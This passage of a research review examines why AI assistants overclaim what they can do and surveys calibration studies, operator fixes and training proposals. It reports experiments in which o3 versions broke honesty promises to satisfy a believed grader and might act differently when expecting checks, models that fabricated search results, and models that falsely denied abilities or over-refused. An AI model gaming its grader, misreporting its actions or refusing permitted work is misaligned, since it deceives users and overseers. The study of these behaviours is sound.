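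*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on correct answers alone raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 88% to above 98%. The model became more accurate but also more overconfident. With almost every estimate near 100%, its confidence is little help in predicting which tasks will fail.

Changing the reward can reverse this. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training for calibration cut the error in a model's stated confidence from 38.3 to 4.9 points, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. If the error had stayed high, that would have been evidence that the cause was a lack of self-knowledge rather than the scoring. The paper concludes that the pretrained model already contained the information needed for calibration.

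Even so, overconfidence can survive this kind of training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces in its own attempts. A model that nearly always states 95% will rarely state 30%, so training has few chances to reward a low estimate. Similarly, if an assistant ends every reply with an offer, training has no replies without one to reward.

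### Reward models that prefer confident wording

The reward model, which scores replies in preference training, may itself give higher scores to confident replies. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models pairs of identical replies, one with a confidence rating of 7 to 10 attached and the other with a rating of 0 to 3. The models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the reply was bad.

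Leng and colleagues conclude that preference training makes models overconfident, but their detailed results are less clear. They tested Llama3-8B on six question sets, with and without written reasoning, and calibration error fell after ordinary preference training in nine of the 12 comparisons. Better answers probably account for part of this drop, because a model that always sounds sure becomes better calibrated when it is right more often.

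In another version, some training prompts asked for a confidence rating, and the ordinary reward model scored the whole reply, including the rating. Calibration error rose in nine of the 12 comparisons. When the model answered without written reasoning, its AUROC was about 0.50 to 0.52 on all six question sets, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The reward model's bias seems to do the most harm when the replies it scores contain statements of confidence.

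Reward models score offers as part of ordinary replies, but Leng and colleagues didn't test how offers affect those scores. Researchers could easily test this by having reward models score the same reply with no offer, with an offer the deployment can keep, and with an offer it can't. If the impossible offer scored no higher than no offer, the explanation would fail for offers.

### Learning what the grader wants

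Models may also learn to work out what their grader rewards and act on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. The researchers then tested whether each copy would keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish a coding task.

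The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 tests of coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied by test.

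This is only indirect evidence about overclaiming. The model was able to keep its promise, the researchers had planted its beliefs, and the versions of o3 they tested were not the ones OpenAI released. But the experiment suggests one way that impossible offers could survive fine-tuning. A model that tries to satisfy its grader might stop making them in conversations that resemble its training, where it expects to be checked, and keep making them elsewhere. This explanation would be wrong if a model's offers didn't change with its beliefs about its grader.

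### Self-descriptions that go out of date

A model can learn what it is able to do from training examples, but these describe a particular deployment at a particular time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reported that this length was growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. At the tenfold rate, a six-month-old description of what the best models can do would understate this length by a factor of about three.

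Progress of this kind leads to underclaiming, but outdated training causes overclaiming when a product loses something the model learned to rely on. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed canvas, a workspace for editing documents and code, from two GPT-5.5 models. A model that had learned to offer a canvas would have kept offering it unless OpenAI changed its instructions or training. Ability can also drop without any visible change to the tools. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 could spend thinking on its Extended setting, and restored it on 4 February. An offer to solve a hard problem could have been reasonable before the reduction but too ambitious while it lasted.

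Outdated or missing information explains some empty promises, but models also fail to use information they have. In the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, a short description of the deployment removed a little under half of the failures when the small models had no tools. When they had a scheduler, the same kind of description left the failure rate almost unchanged.

### Closing offers in ChatGPT

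Some ChatGPT users came to dislike replies that ended with "Would you like me to…" or "If you want…" no matter what they had asked. A common guess was that OpenAI wanted to keep them chatting so that they would keep paying. The guess is reasonable, because longer conversations could benefit the company whether or not the assistant can do what it offers, but OpenAI's release notes don't give a reason for these endings.

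On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would improve the tone of follow-ups and cut "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…". In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the new default model would avoid unnecessary follow-up questions when people asked for casual advice. In August, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec.

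The March and May changes concern how ChatGPT sounds and how often it asks follow-up questions. Fewer closing offers should mean fewer failed ones, but the failure rate could stay the same. Another update, on 3 March, was meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Assistants often state their limits in caveats, so a model that learns to leave out caveats could also state fewer of its limits. OpenAI didn't report any such effect.

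Assistants other than ChatGPT also end replies with offers. In an example from Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, Claude 3 Sonnet confirms that it can draw a skier with text characters and then asks whether the user would like to see one. If raters like such endings, preference training could produce them at any company, even one where nobody is trying to prolong conversations.

OpenAI's own experiments would be the best evidence, because they could show whether closing offers made conversations longer and whether the company considered this when choosing which version to release. If it ignored conversation length, the engagement explanation would be wrong. OpenAI reduced the offers, but that doesn't rule out the explanation, because a company that wants people to keep using its product also has reason to remove something that annoys them.

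### Denying abilities the assistant has

The skier comes from a set of tests in which Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes denied that it could draw. Anthropic asked whether, "morality aside", the model was "physically" able to draw various things with text characters. It answered yes for a cat, a mango and two friends. For a bomb, death and one person bullying another, it replied that it couldn't create images of any kind. Anthropic tried pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects. In about three quarters of them, the model claimed it could draw only the pleasant subject, and in none did it claim it could draw only the unpleasant one.

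Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar pattern when asked to search the code-sharing site GitHub, which it couldn't access. For "delicious fish", it overclaimed by presenting a list of projects as if it had searched. For "rotten fish", it correctly explained that it couldn't search GitHub. Whether the model admitted this limit seems to have depended on how pleasant the topic was.

Anthropic chose these examples because they were striking, and it makes no strong claim about how common the behaviour is or what causes it. The word "physically" may have made Claude 3 Sonnet express less confidence in its abilities. Still, the examples show that the same model can overclaim and underclaim in response to nearly identical requests.

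An available tool can also lead a model to say it can't answer a question that it answers correctly without the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which instrument measures wind speed. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when given a related tool that the questions didn't need, such as a weather lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It had correctly named the anemometer without the tool, but once given the tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

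The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to 38.0%, but many of its failures probably weren't denials, because it called the unnecessary tool in 76.0% of cases.

Training a model to deny abilities can add underclaiming without eliminating overclaiming. Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests for reminders, half in a product with a scheduler and half in a product without one. At first it promises every reminder, including 50 it can't set. Fine-tuning on examples of "I can't set reminders" then teaches it to decline 60% of such requests, whichever product it is in. It now promises 20 reminders it can't set and refuses 30 it could have set. It still makes 50 mistakes because it hasn't learned when to decline.

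Tang and colleagues found a similar result when they used instructions instead of training. They gave the small models firm rules about when to call a tool and when to say they couldn't help. With a scheduler available, the rules lowered the failure rate by 4.4 percentage points but raised over-refusal by 8.8 points. The share of promises made without the necessary call to the scheduler hardly changed.

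The training method may also matter. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) trained models to decide when to call a tool, when to ask a question and when to admit that the available tools weren't enough. Preference training improved these decisions considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

### Why newer models overpromise less

GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate on requests for later action is the best evidence that overclaiming isn't inevitable. OpenAI's models also learn from human text, and there is no sign that the other pressures have disappeared, so something must have counteracted them. OpenAI may have trained the model specifically to avoid empty promises, or a more capable model may be better at inferring what it can do from its tools. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

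The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of overclaiming. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained from answering unanswerable questions only 1.4% of the time on average with an ordinary search tool, and 3.2% when the tool refused to return results. An instruction in the prompt raised the rate to 17.3%. The older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that mostly abstained after the tool refused.

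These were answers rather than promises or offers, and they came from a different company's models. But they are evidence against the idea that overclaiming fades on its own as models become more capable. They fit better with the view that training removes the kinds of overclaiming that developers measure, such as false promises of reminders, and has little effect on other kinds.

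## What can operators do without retraining the model?

Operators, the companies and developers that build products on a model, often can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions, check its replies, give it tools and redesign the screen. The best evidence on such measures comes from Tang and colleagues, who tested three of them on promises that users requested. Nobody seems to have run the same test on offers that models volunteer.

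### Three fixes for empty promises

The easiest fix is the short paragraph of facts about the deployment. It can discourage the model from promising things it can't do, but because it contains no advice, it gives the model no new reason to use the tools it has.

The second fix, a "capability card", adds rules. An assistant with a scheduler must call it immediately if the user wants something done later. It must not promise anything it hasn't scheduled or report an action as done until a tool confirms it. If no tool can do the job, the assistant must say so. These rules could in principle make the model use its tools more, but they could also make it decline too often.

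The third fix checks each finished reply before the user sees it. A detector lists the promises, fixed rules compare them with what the deployment can do, and a judge looks for claims of actions that no tool performed. If the reply fails, the model that wrote it gets instructions to remove the false parts, state what it can't do and keep the rest. In the study, 29.2% of replies needed rewriting.

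The table shows how each fix changed the results of the four small models as general assistants, in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler | Promises without the needed call, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 | +6.4 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 | +0.7 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 | −5.6 |

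Without tools, the assistant could serve none of the requests, so over-refusal couldn't rise. The failure rate there was about 5% with the card and about 3% with rewriting. With a scheduler, rewriting reduced failures much more than the card did and raised over-refusal far less. Requests to remember something were the hardest to fix. Across both roles, models without tools failed on 82% of these requests at first, 56% with the facts, 28% with the card and 14% after rewriting.

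The results probably overstate somewhat how much rewriting helps, because the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the new versions. Human annotators disagreed with about three in ten of its failure verdicts, and rewriting a reply that was already fine would still count as an improvement.

The checker also ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, which rarely failed when it did the assistant's job itself. An operator that can afford to run GPT-6.1 Sol on every reply might do about as well by having it write the replies. A smaller checker would be cheaper, but the study doesn't show how well one would work.

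### Why the scheduler still goes unused

None of the three fixes reliably makes a model call a tool it already has. The facts describe the scheduler but don't include an instruction to use it. The share of promises without the needed call even rose by 6.4 points, though this could be due to chance.

Although the card includes an instruction to call the scheduler, that share didn't fall. The models mostly responded to the card by promising less, which reduced failures but also led them to turn down requests for reminders they could have set.

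Rewriting can't add a missing tool call because it changes only the text. If the assistant promised a reminder without scheduling it, the user learns from the new reply that no reminder exists. The user can then set a phone alarm, which is better than waiting for a reminder that never comes, but the assistant could have set the reminder itself. Assistants with a memory tool often claimed to have saved something without calling it, which may be why rewriting raised their over-refusal by 5.0 points.

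An operator could instead send the draft back to the model, ask it to make the call, and show the user only the second attempt. Tang and colleagues didn't test this. Better instructions may also help with particular tools. In May 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions in ChatGPT to help ensure that it called the image generator when users wanted a picture, but the release note includes no measurements.

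### Checking offers before the user sees them

Tang and colleagues' checker excludes offers, so "Want me to email you the summary?" passes even if the assistant has no email tool. An operator could change the rule to check whether the assistant has the tools it would need if the user said yes. The checker would then catch offers to send emails or set reminders in products that lack the tools to do so.

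Removing an offer the assistant can't fulfill is also easier than repairing a promise it can't keep. The user hasn't asked for the offered task, so a program can often delete the offer and leave the rest of the reply unchanged.

The existing fixes could also remove good offers. The card for assistants without tools forbids the model to "promise or offer" any action after the reply, and the rewriting instructions have a similar ban. Taken literally, both rule out "Want me to draft it?", even though the assistant could write the draft on its next turn. The over-refusal rate wouldn't show this loss, because it counts only requests. An operator that adapts these instructions should limit the ban to actions the deployment can't perform.

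Asking the model whether it has the right tools is less reliable than a fixed rule. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, nine models had to judge whether a task was feasible after the researchers removed a tool the task needed. The share of cases in which they wrongly went ahead ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B).

Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average from 54.6% to 17.5%. The 54.6% matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average, not the average across all nine models, so this comparison may cover only that model. The measure also ignores feasible tasks, so a planner that rejected every task would get a perfect score.

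*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding only caution can make an agent worse at feasible tasks. The study left GPT-5.5 unchanged and used a program to search for better instructions, control steps and stopping rules around it. One search rewarded the agent only for stopping correctly on impossible tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the version it selected was no better at stopping than the original, and success on feasible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

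A second search also rewarded completing feasible tasks, and the version it produced kept the 59.4%. Each figure comes from one run of 32 tasks, but the drop is large. An operator who adjusts a prompt until the bad offers disappear could likewise lose many good ones without noticing, unless they count both.

### A table of measured success rates

A fixed rule can determine whether an email tool exists, but not whether a model will get a long calculation right. To estimate that, the operator needs to know how often this deployment succeeds at this kind of task, with these tools and at this length. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers.

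| Task | Tool | Size | Successes | Offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | None | 3 digits each | 97 of 100 | Yes |
| Multiply two numbers | None | 8 digits each | 22 of 100 | No |
| Multiply two numbers | Python | 8 digits each | 99 of 100 | Yes |
| Sort comments by tone | Python | 20 comments | 91 of 100 | Yes |
| Sort comments by tone | Python | 300 comments | 64 of 100 | No |

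The last column uses a threshold of 80%. The break-even success rate is *c*/(*v* + *c*), where *v* is the value of a working result and *c* is the harm from a failed one. This is 80% if the harm is four times the value. An operator might set the threshold lower for a trivia quiz and higher for a tax calculation.

When an offer falls below the threshold, the program could narrow it rather than delete it. For example, the assistant could offer to sort the first 20 comments instead of all 300. Some offers will match no row. Deleting them all would lose useful ideas that nobody had thought to test, but keeping them would let unmeasured offers through.

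The operator can fill in the table by running each task repeatedly. *Blind Spots* (2026) does this, counting runs that end in an error as failures. It then compares the result with the average of five estimates the model gives beforehand. The comparison would show the operator where the model is overconfident.

Each row needs a fair number of attempts. If 18 of 20 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so it may be below 80%. The attempts should also come from offers the assistant makes in real use.

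*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. It describes a gate that can veto an agent's next action when the agent's record of past actions may be wrong. When the researchers made some actions fail silently, the gate raised task success by 18.7 points in a simulated household and by about 5 points in a web shop and a phone simulator. But gates tuned on artificial situations didn't work reliably on live agents.

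### How the table goes out of date

A model's success rate can change while its name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent thinking at its Standard and Light settings, and reduced Standard again in February. A table of success rates measured in December might then have overstated how often the model would finish a long calculation correctly.

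New features make tables and stated facts understate what an assistant can do. On 29 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, and automations that start when something changes in a connected app. A month later, some American subscribers to the Pro plan could get updates from their dot by text. An offer to text the user when a report arrives could therefore be achievable for one of those subscribers but impossible for someone on a free plan in France. The table and the stated facts have to match each user's account, not just the product.

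An assistant that keeps a record of what worked can do worse than one without a record. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task such as scheduling a meeting, then changed a detail of the tool without telling them. In one version, the field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted calls that used the old name, but stored the meeting without participants.

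When the documentation didn't fully explain the tool, agents with up-to-date experience succeeded every time, and agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time and reported success in 92% of their failed runs.

Announcing the update barely helped. Telling the agents to read the documentation helped only when that instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Checking the stored result afterwards worked, but took more than twice as many model calls. These agents were carrying out requests, not making offers, but an assistant that bases its offers on old successes could make the same mistake.

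Operators can limit the problem by rerunning part of the table after every change to the model, its settings or its tools. Suppose a task used to succeed 90% of the time. If the operator runs it ten times and raises an alarm when fewer than seven runs succeed, the test will catch a drop to 50% about 83% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1% of the time.

### Showing the model its past failures

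An operator could also put the model's past results in the conversation and let it decide what to offer. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, some models became more selective after seeing their failures but hardly got better at telling which tasks they could do. Such feedback would therefore remove some offers of tasks the model can do along with some of those it can't.

Past failures left in the history can also make the model worse at the work itself. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Inserting failed actions and their error messages into an agent's history lowered its success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 points. Inserting neutral text lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9 points, so part of the drop came from the extra text alone, but the failures lowered it more in every matched comparison.

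A short summary of each tool's past results may avoid some of this damage. In an example from *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a study of whether one chance failure sways an agent's next decision, one export tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and another in 145 of 240. The better tool then fails once, which lowers its success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so the agent should keep using it. A model that sees only the latest failure can't take the earlier runs into account. Totals would give it a better basis for deciding what to offer, but they go out of date like any other success rates.

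### Adding the missing tool

Adding a tool can enable an assistant to do what it offers, so the user doesn't lose anything. But a tool fixes only the failures it was built for. When Tang and colleagues gave models a memory, the share of promises that failed because the assistant lacked the ability fell from 43.9% to 3.8%, but 59.5% still failed because the assistant couldn't act later.

Private memory fixes most Hangman games but doesn't help with long multiplication, so an operator should check which offers fail before deciding what to build. The operator should then measure the deployment again, because a new tool can make a model say it can't do things it could do without the tool.

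### Telling users what is missing

Operators could display a notice such as "This chat can't open web pages or set reminders." A user who read it would know to ignore an offer to set a reminder, though the notice wouldn't change what the model offers. No published experiment seems to test whether users read such notices or accept fewer bad offers because of them.

As long as the notice was accurate, it would not lead users to turn down useful offers. If the operator added a reminder tool and forgot to update the notice, users might decline reminders the assistant could set. The notice would also work better for missing tools than for tasks that sometimes succeed, since few users would study a list of success rates by number of digits.

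### Switching off the offers

ChatGPT has a setting for follow-up suggestions, but turning it off doesn't reliably stop the model from writing offers in its replies. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, an editor describes turning the setting off and still getting offers. The instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions" didn't work either. The offers stopped only after the editor told ChatGPT never to end a response with a question.

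The same editor reports in TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* that a longer instruction reduced the offers from the models of early 2026 but didn't end them. Several users in *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, also found that the setting had no effect on offers in the reply, though one got rid of them in a web browser. These are a few people's experiences, and none of them checked whether the offers would have worked.

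A ban on closing questions can also block useful ones, such as what time the user wants a reminder. A ban on all offers removes those likely to succeed along with those likely to fail. The next table compares several measures on the earlier example of 100 offers, where 60 have a 90% chance of success and 40 have a 5% chance. The results are for a user who accepts every offer and a new tool that raises the chance of success from 5% to 90% for 20 offers.

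| Measure | Offers left | Expected successes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| Delete 40 offers at random | 60 | 34 | 26 |
| Delete the 40 bad offers | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Add the tool | 100 | 73 | 27 |
| Add the tool and delete the other 20 bad offers | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Switch off all offers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random deletion is a useful baseline for any check, because a check that does no better only reduces the number of offers. Switching off all offers is better than changing nothing only if a failure does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a success does good. It is better than deleting the 40 bad offers only if a failure does more than nine times as much harm as a success does good.

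## How could a model be trained to make offers it can keep?

Only further training can stop a model from writing bad offers, although an operator can delete them afterward. Researchers have trained models to decline exam questions they would get wrong, to detect missing tools and to predict whether they will finish a text game. Nobody seems to have published similar training for offers that an assistant volunteers. The training schemes described here are therefore proposals, based on methods that researchers have tested on answers and tool use.

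### When an offer is worth making

Suppose a successful offer gives the user a benefit of *b*, a failed one does harm of *c*, and making no offer does neither. An assistant should make an offer only if its chance of success, *p*, is above the break-even rate, *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, the break-even rate is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%.

In the earlier example of 100 offers, the assistant was 85% confident in every offer, so its estimated gain was 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 per offer. But the true average success rate was 56%, so it lost 0.76 per offer. It applied the rule correctly to a wrong probability, much like the models in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, whose choices fitted their inflated estimates. An assistant that could tell the 60 good offers from the 40 bad ones would make only the good ones and gain 0.60 per offer.

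An offer also takes up the user's attention, even if the user declines it. The objective in *PASK* (2026), a study of proactive assistants, subtracts a weighted penalty for interruption from the value of the help. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) traces this kind of trade-off to a 1999 paper by Horvitz. If each interruption carries a penalty of *k* and a share *a* of users accept, the threshold becomes (*c* + *k*/*a*)/(*b* + *c*). With *k* = 0.1, it is 77.5% if everyone accepts and 87.5% if one user in five does. If only one in twenty accepts, the threshold is above 100%, so the assistant should not make the offer even if it never fails at the task.

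*Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested a game assistant that gave advice as people played, and four of the ten participants complained about the interruptions, though rarely about the advice itself. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study in which 18 people accepted identical suggestions three times as often when the moment seemed appropriate to them. An offer at the end of a reply probably interrupts less than a pop-up in the middle of a game, so *k* may be small in a chat.

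### Training data from executed offers

To apply the rule, a model needs a good estimate of *p*. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's confidence in a task should match its success rate over many attempts. For two of the three models they tested on mathematics problems, a probe trained on the model's activations estimated this rate better than checking whether one sampled answer was right.

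A developer could collect offers that the model made without being asked, accept each one, and have the model attempt the task perhaps ten times in the same deployment. The results would determine what the model learns to write in each conversation.

In the earlier conversation about holiday costs, the offer of a spreadsheet succeeds in nine runs out of ten when the deployment can create files, so the developer keeps it. In a deployment that cannot create files, the offer always fails, but the assistant could write a table in the chat. The developer qualifies the offer: "Want me to lay this out as a table you can paste into a spreadsheet?" The developer should test this new offer too. An offer to remind everyone to pay on Friday fails in both deployments because neither has a scheduler. The developer removes it and leaves the rest of the reply unchanged.

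Ten runs are enough for clear cases like these, but not for offers near the threshold. If the threshold is 75%, an offer needs at least eight successes in ten runs to stay. An offer that works 90% of the time will fall short in about 7% of tests, and one that works only 60% of the time will pass in about 17%. The developer should test borderline offers with more runs.

Offers that depend on a missing tool take less compute to label. A rule like the one Tang and colleagues use for promises could mark the reminder as impossible without trying it, which would leave more runs for spreadsheets and calculations.

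Each conversation should also appear in several deployments, so that the model doesn't learn a fixed list of limits. If the same conversation appears with and without a scheduler, and the right reply differs, the model has to use the tool list to get both right. The developer should vary the tools' names and descriptions, and the assistant's memory and running time. The model can't learn to use information it doesn't receive, so if nothing in its instructions or tool list shows whether it will run again tomorrow, the developer has to add that fact.

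The data must also include enough failures. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations which questions it would fail to solve. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was insufficient because the models failed so few of them. Likewise, a developer who collected only summaries and short translations would have few examples of bad offers.

### Checking synthetic conversations with a rubric

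Developers also train models on conversations written by a stronger model, and these can contain bad offers. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn ordinary web text into 10,000 conversations between users and assistants with tools. When refining the conversations, they prompted the model to show assistants anticipating users' needs and offering suggestions in advance.

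Another model, Qwen3-32B, then checked the conversations against a rubric. One item covers wrong claims about ability. A conversation fails that item if, in any turn, the assistant says it can't do something that its tools allow, goes ahead with a request that they can't handle, or responds to such a request without clearly explaining the limit.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on data that had passed this check scored 30.25% overall on a tool-use test, compared with 27.38% without the check. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 44.88% with the check and 44.25% without it. On tasks where a necessary function was missing, the check raised the smaller model's score from 25% to 30% but lowered the larger one's from 40.5% to 40%. Results on a second test, with customer-service tasks, were mixed. The rubric also covers invented tool inputs and misremembered context, and the experiment removed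 the whole check, so how much the item on ability helped is unknown.

Both of the rubric's examples of ability errors concern requests, so to use the rubric for offers, a developer would have to add the case where an assistant proposes something its tools can't do. Even then, the judge reads only the conversation, in which a model has also invented the tools' results. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an assistant at a picture framer's says that non-glare glass comes in sizes up to 60 by 70 cm, then offers a 54 by 74 cm frame as one that would work. The customer accepts, and the order eventually goes through. A program that compared the measurements would have caught the mistake.

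### Supervised examples

*R-Tuning* (2023) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to admit ignorance. The method is to find the questions a model gets wrong, then train it to reply "I don't know" to them, as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) explains. The resulting models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything. To apply this to offers, a developer would train the model on the replies whose offers had been kept, qualified or removed.

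This kind of training can damage the abilities that the model is learning to judge. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide whether to solve a question themselves or pass it to a stronger model. They labeled each question by running the model on it five times before training. Models that learned to write only the decision kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so the labels no longer matched what they could do.

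Models that learned to write a reason before the decision kept 83% to 91% on average. In further tests on two of the models, the researchers avoided most of the damage by updating fewer weights or mixing in ordinary mathematics tasks. Training on offers would use whole replies instead of one-word decisions, so it might do less harm, but the developer should still measure the model's abilities again after training.

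The labels would also have to be stricter for offers. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues counted a math question as solvable if any of the five attempts was right. A task with a 30% chance of success would be labeled solvable 83% of the time, but a user who accepts an offer usually gets only one attempt.

### Preference pairs

For preference training, a developer could write pairs of replies that differ only in the offer, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer something else about the reply. If an offer that works gains *b* = 1 and one that fails loses *c* = 3, an offer that works 90% of the time is worth 0.60 on average, and one that works 5% of the time is worth −2.80. The developer should therefore rank a reply with the first offer above the same reply with no offer, and a reply with the second offer below it. Both kinds of pair are needed, because training only on pairs that favour the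 reply without an offer would teach the model to stop making offers.

A plain preference pair shows which reply is better but not by how much, so an offer that loses 2.80 on average would count the same as one that loses 0.05. The developer could give more weight to mistakes with larger average losses and leave out close pairs, which are often in the wrong order because the labels are noisy.

The best evidence for this method comes from tool use. In *When2Call*, models learned more from preference training than from ordinary fine-tuning. A related method could help with the wording of offers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which a model's reward depends on how confident a listener becomes in its answers. For offers, the reward could be highest when the wording leads a listener to accept offers that will work and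 decline the rest.

### Playing out accepted offers

In reinforcement learning, the model could learn from the results of its own offers. It would write several replies to the same conversation. Whenever a reply contained an offer, a simulated user would accept it and the model would attempt the work in a copy of the deployment. A program would check the result against a test written before the work began. The reply would score *b* − *k* if the work passed and −*c* − *k* if the work failed. A reply with no offer would score 0. Training would make replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

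Suppose *k* is 0 and the model writes eight replies about holiday costs. Four offer a spreadsheet and deliver it, and each scores 1. Two offer nothing and score 0. The other two offer a reminder in a deployment without a scheduler and score −3. The average is −0.25, so the spreadsheet replies are 1.25 points above average, the replies without an offer are 0.25 above, and the reminder replies are 2.75 below. The same reward may also make the model better at making spreadsheets, as well as at choosing when to offer them.

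A common version of this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides these differences by the spread of the group's scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) leaves this step out because it would make the size of the training signal depend on which forecasts were in the group. With offers, the division could give a harmless mistake as much weight as a serious one.

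The penalty for failure is essential, because if *c* and *k* were 0, any offer with a chance of success would be worth making. *BAPO* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The model's accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, but the share of questions to which it replied "I don't know" fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) uses a reward closer to the rule for offers. It encourages the model to decline a problem if the model's accuracy over several attempts is below a chosen threshold, and to answer if it is above.

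Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. Models trained this way made the best decisions in most of their comparisons and kept their ability to solve the questions.

The resulting decisions also seem to depend partly on each model's own abilities. On 722 programming problems, the researchers compared two models' decisions with the models' own success rates and with those of another model, OLMoE. The decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate after controlling for OLMoE's, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's after controlling for the model's own. But a single other model is a weak measure of general difficulty. The earlier studies, which compared many models without training them to assess themselves, found that models had almost no private knowledge of their own abilities.

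### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Operators would need the model's probability that it can do a task to set their own thresholds for offers. A model that learns only which offers to make does not provide this probability, but a developer can ask the model for it and train the model's answers with the Brier score.

Let *p* be the true chance of success and *q* the probability the model states. With chance *p* the task succeeds and the squared error is (1 − *q*)², and with chance 1 − *p* it fails and the squared error is *q*². The expected error is therefore

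*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the squared term before it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The model therefore gets the lowest expected error by stating the true probability.

Some other penalties that look reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and the outcome, the expected penalty would be *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is above 50%, the expected penalty falls as *q* rises, so a model with a 56% chance of success would do best to state 100%.

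Damani and colleagues combine the Brier score with a reward for correct answers. Their reward is *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated probability of being right. If the true probability is *p* and the model states it, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

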